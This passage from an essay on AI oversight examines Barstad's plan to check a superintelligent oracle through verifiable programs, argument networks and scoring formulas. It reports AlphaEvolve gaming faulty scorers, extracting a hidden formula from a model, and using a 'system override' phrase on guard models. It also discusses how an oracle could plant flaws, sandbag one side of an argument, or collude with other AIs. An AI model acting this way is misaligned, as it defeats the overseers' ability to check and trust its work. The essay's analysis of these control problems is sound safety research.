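A program that looks general may be correct only on the inputs people score. One problem asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an *n*-by-*n* grid while leaving exactly one cell bare in each row and column. The instructions called for a method that worked for every *n*, but the scoring program tried only perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those sizes, which takes *n* + 2√*n* − 3 tiles, or 45 when *n* is 36. On other sizes, one of its programs found the best answer only some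 of the time. Some of the programs had stumbled on something that worked for perfect squares, a real example of how performance can differ inside and outside Barstad's test range.

AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in the scoring, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some scoring programs checked a requirement such as "this function is never negative" only at selected points, so a false solution could pass while breaking the requirement between them. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs could send questions to a cheap language model that had been given a hidden formula and instructed not to reveal it. The best programs worded their questions so that the model's reply included the formula. The researchers then restricted the model to answering yes or no.

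In another experiment, cheap language models played guards in a logic puzzle about hidden prizes. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that should have won $110 every time, but they won only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood them. AlphaEvolve tried simpler wording, and finally wrote a program that won the full $110 by telling the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully.

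The researchers could see what had happened because the trick was in plain English and AlphaEvolve had described it as an attack on the guards' instructions. Readable programs help people catch an author that doesn't try to hide its methods, but a dishonest oracle would not label its tricks.

### How readable is readable?

Researchers often call a program readable because of the kind of program it is, without testing whether people can understand it. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports that AI-written programs for landing a simulated spacecraft are much easier to interpret than neural networks. But neural networks are very hard to interpret, so a program can be much easier and still be too complicated for anyone to find a deliberate fault in it.

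*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example of a supposedly readable rule for scheduling jobs. The rule multiplies five measurements by numbers such as 0.79 and −1.84, adds 1, and gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if the total is above zero. A reader can follow the arithmetic and see which measurements count for or against that choice. It is much harder to say why a number is −1.84 instead of −1.5, so a dishonest author could choose numbers that favour certain jobs. The paper uses a language model to explain the program and leaves studies with human readers to future work.

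People can make programs easier to check by restricting the language the AI writes them in. For example, coding rules from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require every loop that is meant to finish to have a limit that a tool can confirm, and forbid functions from calling themselves. But a restricted language may be unable to express the best strategy. *DiPRL* (2026), which produces programs in a small, readable language without loops, warns that if the best strategy needs a loop, the method may settle for a readable program that performs worse.

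A superintelligence could probably write better programs in a restricted language than today's models can, but it could not write a program that the language cannot express. Overseers could start with the strictest language and relax it one feature at a time, stopping when the program is good enough or when they can no longer check it. For some tasks, the program would become too hard to check before it was good enough.

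## Using checked programs to check more, and whether that leads to a trustworthy AI

Whether a program is too hard to check depends partly on the tools available, and Barstad hopes overseers could get better tools from the oracle itself. They would start with narrow programs simple enough to check by hand, use those to check harder programs, and so on. Each round would widen the range of things they could safely request, ending with an AI they had good reason to trust. Philipp's zero-trust project is a small working example, in which AI-written checkers helped certify the answers that their own verification depended on.

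### One round of the loop

Suppose the oracle has written a program that plans delivery routes, in fast, dense code that nobody can follow. The overseers also have a narrow program that rewrites code and supplies a formal proof that the new version always gives the same output as the original. They run it on the route planner and get a longer, slower version they can read. If their proof checker accepts the proof, anything they learn about the slow version's output is also true of the fast version's. They don't have to trust the rewriting program, because the checker verifies its proof.

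A proof that shows where two programs can differ may be as useful as a proof that they always agree. Barstad suggests proving that two programs agree except on a stated set of inputs. For two calendar programs, the exceptions might be years divisible by 100, and the overseers would only have to work out which program handles those years correctly.

Other tools would search for bugs, propose tests, or turn code into a description that people can compare with their request. Barstad doesn't expect a program that analyzes only code to find every bug, since some bugs depend on what people wanted. But several bug finders built on different principles would make faults harder to hide. The overseers could also ask for programs that write other programs. For example, they could request a program that writes a simulator for any physical system they describe, rather than a simulator of one chemical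 reactor, and test it on systems they can measure.

With each of these tools, the overseers can confirm some things for themselves, but a dishonest oracle that wrote the tool would still have something to exploit:

| What the tool does | What the overseers can confirm | What the oracle could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites code, with a proof | Both versions give the same output | The clearer version could make a fault look harmless |
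| Describes code | The description fits the inputs they try | The description could omit what happens on other inputs |
| Searches for bugs | Each reported bug is real | The tool could leave some bugs unreported |
| Writes programs | Each program passes its own checks | Every program could contain the same hidden fault |

### How an early error spreads

Suppose the proof system behind the rewriting program treats whole numbers as unlimited, while the computer stores them in 32 bits. The system can then "prove" that two programs match when they differ on large numbers. The overseers read a sound bug finder but run a faster rewrite that misses bugs involving large numbers, and they use it to approve a program that writes other programs. Each approval looks reasonable, but because they all rely on the flawed proof system, everything the approved program writes may contain bugs of this kind.

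Even without any deceit, confidence falls quickly when each checked program is used to check the next. If the overseers are 90 per cent sure of each program, assuming the ones before it are sound, they can be only about 35 per cent sure that ten in a row are sound. At 99 per cent each, they can be about 90 per cent sure. Tests that don't rely on the earlier programs help, such as comparing the last program's answers directly with measurements.

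Later programs can also expose earlier errors. A better bug finder might discover the flaw in the proof system, and overseers who had recorded which approvals relied on that system could then redo them. This works well for accidental errors, but an oracle that wrote every program could plant flaws in them and make each program overlook the flaws in the others. This is another reason to get some of the checkers from a different source.

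### Arguments in small steps

Formal proofs work only for claims people can state precisely. Barstad wants the loop to cover vaguer claims too, such as the claim that a new AI's design has the properties people mean by "aligned". The oracle would supply an argument network for these claims. Each node contains either an assumption or one small step of reasoning, and someone who accepts every node has accepted the whole argument.

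For a program that looks up patients' records, one node's conclusion might be that the first routine puts the records in alphabetical order, and another's that the second routine finds any name in an alphabetical list. A third node's conclusion, drawn from these two, would be that the program finds any patient on file. A reviewer can judge the third node without knowing how anyone established the first two. Barstad expects that a careful reviewer might still need 30 to 60 minutes for a single node, partly to learn what its terms mean.

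A large network could have far more nodes than people have time to review, and reading a superintelligence's arguments may be dangerous. Barstad would therefore show people few or none of the nodes. Programs would predict whether careful reviewers would accept each node and how they would answer standard questions about it, such as whether it lists every assumption it uses. The overseers could start by testing these predictions on arguments written by people. Anyone who reviewed the oracle's arguments would have no internet access and little contact with the oracle's operators.

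A formula would then turn the predictions into a score for the whole network. It could give more weight to reviewers who are hard to talk into contradictory claims. It could also reject any step that doesn't follow one of a few fixed templates, such as the one used in "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal".

The score would also depend on how the nodes connect. If a conclusion needs 20 steps in a row, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all 20 are right about 82 per cent of the time. A second, independent chain of 20 steps to the same conclusion raises the chance that at least one chain is sound to about 97 per cent. If the second chain repeats a mistake from the first in different words, it adds much less, so the formula also has to include an estimate of which nodes are likely to be wrong together.

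The imaginary friend doubts that people could follow some arguments however finely the oracle divided them, because a single step may involve many unfamiliar concepts. Barstad accepts that the method might fail for this reason, but he is cautiously optimistic because there are usually many ways to argue for a conclusion, and the oracle needs only one that people can follow. It could also argue indirectly. For example, instead of explaining a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, it could write a program that proves theorems and argue that the program is reliable.

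### Wiggle room

A high score is meaningless if the oracle can get one for any conclusion. Barstad calls this problem "wiggle room", the freedom to argue for contradictory conclusions while still meeting a set of requirements.

Some requirements leave the oracle no way to argue for a false claim. Suppose that to argue that a number isn't prime, the oracle has to supply two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to it. For 91 it can supply 7 and 13. For 97 one of the two numbers would have to be below 10, and no whole number from 2 to 9 divides 97, so even a superintelligence can't supply a pair. Without the words "above 1", the oracle could supply 1 and 97, and could argue in the same way that any prime number isn't prime.

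Nobody can settle the matter as neatly for arguments in words, so Barstad would look for wiggle room by experiment. The overseers choose a claim, then ask for the highest-scoring argument that it is true and the highest-scoring argument that it is false. If both score highly, the scoring formula is faulty, and the overseers learn this without knowing which side is right. Other AIs would propose better formulas and earn points for reducing wiggle room. These AIs would also have to preserve what Barstad calls reach, the range of questions on which some answer can score highly, because a formula that rejects every argument has no wiggle room but is useless.

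A formula could also pass this test by being biased, for instance by giving high scores only to conclusions its author likes. Barstad would make this harder by requiring formulas to be short, which leaves little space for a list of favoured conclusions. The part that scores a single node would not have access to the rest of the network, so it couldn't easily favour one side. The overseers could then repeat the experiment on the formulas themselves, by asking for two that obey these restrictions but support opposite conclusions. If the AIs can find such a pair, the restrictions are too loose.

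People's shared mistakes are harder to deal with. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky warns that people who rate an AI's work make systematic, predictable errors. If nearly all reviewers would accept a false claim and reject the true one, asking for arguments on both sides reveals no contradiction.

Barstad agrees about the errors but replies that people are also predictably right in some circumstances. A magician finds it much harder to fool an audience that supplies the ball and cup and films the trick from several angles. A formula could allow only the kinds of step that people judge well. That seems achievable for arguments about code, where the overseers can test many of the conclusions by running the code. It is much less certain for arguments about what an AI should value.

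The experiment also depends on the oracle trying equally hard on both sides. Suppose the oracle wants people to believe that an unsafe design is safe. It writes the best argument it can for the design and a deliberately poor one against it. The first scores 95 out of 100 and the second 40, which is what the overseers would expect if the design were safe.

When the imaginary friend asks how to guarantee equal effort, Barstad jokingly leaves that "as an exercise to the reader". The method assumes AIs that try to maximise their points on every request, and it rewards them for exposing contradictions that others have missed. This competition should work if the AIs want the points, but if they would all gain more from the same deception, none of them has a reason to expose it. This gap is serious because the oracle could exploit it on the claims that people can't check in any other way.

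### Requesting a new AI

With these tools, the overseers could ask for an AI that answers as honestly as it can, together with a network of arguments that the design fits this description. In one of Barstad's outlines, they request several such AIs based on different methods, run each on its own isolated computer, and compare the answers. To avoid manipulation, they would not read the code or the arguments until they had better safeguards.

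This order gives up much of what made narrow programs attractive. The overseers would be running general AIs based on a score, without anyone having read their code. If the AIs agreed, they might all be honest, or they might agree only because one oracle had designed them all. Barstad calls this an intermediate step, but it is risky unless the overseers have already solved the problem of equal effort.

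### Whether people can check anything powerful enough

Yudkowsky argues that no plan of this kind can succeed. His argument concerns pivotal acts, meaning actions drastic enough to end the danger from unsafe AI, such as preventing anyone else from building it. A superintelligence would be useful for this because it could use facts people don't know to find plans they can't, but people who lack those facts can't foresee everything the plan will do. He concludes that no output can be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. He compares the overseers to people in the thirteenth century who see the design of an air conditioner and don't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics they don't know.

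Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since checking is much easier than creating in almost every field of research and development. He also denied that any single act has to be decisive. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research and convincingly demonstrating the risk, and people could check these one at a time.

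The air conditioner example gives some support to both of them. People in the thirteenth century could have switched one on and felt the cold air without understanding the design. But testing it in a room would not have revealed that some refrigerants damage the ozone layer. Testing whether a design does what people wanted is usually easier than testing whether it does anything else.

Barstad's loop would help here, because people would use simulators they had already checked to judge a plan, instead of relying on their own knowledge. They would still have to trust the simulators outside the range where they had tested them, and a plan unlike anything people have tried would fall mostly outside that range. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger against the most ambitious requests than against a series of modest ones.

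The MIRI list also warns that AIs assigned to check each other may cooperate instead. An AI that designs a dangerous machine could offer half of the gains to any AI that approves the design. They don't need to communicate if each can work out from the other's code that it would keep its side of the bargain. A narrow program that only compares two pieces of code has no aims to bargain over, which is a good reason to use one as a checker. But the oracle that wrote the program may have such aims, so the overseers still have to check the program.

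### A client who doesn't know what to ask

The alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes much of the problem to the people making the requests. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The client knows too little to see that this is impossible. Wentworth expects people who ask an AI to solve alignment to be in the same position. They would ask the wrong questions and misread the answers without noticing, so they couldn't improve by trial and error. He advises them to learn more about alignment first.

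One reader objected that this would rule out most office work, since managers routinely rely on work they couldn't do themselves. Wentworth answered that such arrangements usually succeed because the work is fairly standard or the managers have relevant expertise. He gave the example of an uncle in the septic business who hired someone to write an app to track customers and got one that was slow and buggy. Another reader pointed out that the uncle didn't need to know programming to see that the app was slow. Wentworth agreed, but said the uncle did need to know programming to recognise a competent programmer before paying for the whole app.

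Barstad replied that argument networks do address the client's ignorance. After a quick look, Wentworth saw no way for overseers to check whether the reviewers were judging the steps correctly. Barstad answered that the search for contradictory high-scoring arguments was meant to provide that check. Wentworth pointed out that a formula can avoid contradictions without rewarding the truth.

Barstad accepted this and relied on the restrictions on formulas to guard against bias. Barstad expects a formula that misleads people about only a few chosen questions to be harder to make than an unbiased one, so it should lose to a shorter, unbiased formula. This is the same reasoning as in the contest to calculate the area of a square, and it has the same weakness outside the test range.

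Argument networks would work well for the client in the sketch, if the client thought to ask for arguments that the drawing was possible and that it was impossible. Only the second could succeed, because on a flat sheet, two lines that are both perpendicular to a third are parallel to each other, so even three mutually perpendicular lines are impossible.

Overseers might likewise ask for an AI that never says anything false, when the real danger is an AI that misleads them with carefully chosen true statements. A perfect argument that the design met their request would then give them false confidence. Barstad's reply deals better with Wentworth's worry about judging answers than with his worry about choosing questions.

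### Whether checking is easier than creating

Many hopes for using AI in alignment research depend on work being easier to check than to create. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* calls this a very general principle that also holds for alignment research. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth identifies this principle as his main disagreement with Christiano. He writes that if checking were generally easy, delegating work would be viable in some deep, general sense.

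Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a program can be harder than writing one, since anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it stops. A commenter replied that people can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, just as the overseers refuse programs without proofs.

The answer therefore depends on whether the oracle has to supply a proof with its program. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, show that, in a precise sense, finding true statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies. An oracle that has to supply a proof does the harder part of the work, which the overseers may otherwise have to do themselves.

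Wentworth has a better argument when the program's author is hostile. To confirm that software is secure, people have to rule out every possible attack, while someone hiding a flaw only needs them to miss one. The commenter answered that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so overseers could have other AIs look for flaws. As evidence, the commenter cited entries in a contest for deceptive C code, where laypeople could recognise the flaw fairly easily once someone had explained the trick.

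Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice flaws that were too hard to confirm, so not having seen any proves little. That is a fair point in general, but the commenter had a good response for software: someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by attacking the system.

Another commenter asked what happens when the AI reports no more flaws. This matters more if the oracle is dishonest, because a report of no more flaws is reassuring only if the AI searched as hard as it could, whereas overseers can confirm a reported flaw without trusting the AI. Asking for arguments on both sides has the same weakness.

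Wentworth also finds hidden faults in everyday products. A chair, desk and screen can seem comfortable at first but hold the neck at an awkward angle that makes it sore hours later. Other commenters replied that the main purpose of a chair is easy to check, and that people are still better off buying chairs than making them. They are right, but an unchecked property of a new AI could do far more harm than a sore neck.

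Sceptics also argue that a formal specification usually takes about as much work to write as the program itself. De Moura's three-line function, which served as the specification for a more complicated program, shows that this isn't always so. The sceptics' claim is closer to the truth for tasks that people find hard to describe.

AI has also made creating things much faster than checking them by hand. Monperrus observes that AI can now write a scientific paper in minutes, while reviewers spend hours on each submission. He recommends never pairing "an infinite producer with a finite checker" and calls for automated checking. Overseers of a superintelligence would face an extreme version of this problem, so they would need something like Barstad's loop even if checking each program were easier than writing it.

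### Developers who skip the checks

All these checks take time, and a less careful developer could ask for answers and act on them. Barstad's imaginary friend says that another, less scrupulous team will eventually build a superintelligence. Barstad grants this and returns to the question of which uses are safer. In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky writes that one company might discover that its AI was dangerous and refuse to run it, only for another company to destroy the world two years later. Christiano shares some of this concern. He expects that stopping people from building powerful AI will be difficult, because countries have often failed to cooperate even when they had less to gain by cheating.

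Careless developers may also find their work easier to automate. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that people can measure progress in AI's abilities by objective results such as revenue and can try again after a failure, whereas in alignment they have to rely on fallible judgement and may not get a second chance. *Can we safely automate alignment research* itself argues that difficulties in checking AI's work also slow down research on AI's abilities, and that businesses will put a lot of effort into overcoming them. But it warns that the solutions may arrive too late to help with alignment.

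The careful approach isn't always slower. In the Pong experiment, a program chose its moves far faster than a language model could. Once the overseers have checked a program, others can copy it at almost no cost, so a careful developer could give rivals an alternative to asking their own oracles. Christiano similarly hopes that aligned AI systems would use up opportunities that an unaligned one might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

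Sharing programs in this way would work best for common tasks such as compressing data or planning routes. It would help little where the reward goes to whoever acts first, because a developer who skips six months of checking gains a six-month lead. In those cases, a careful developer would need either a lead long enough to cover the time the checks take or rules requiring its rivals to do them too.
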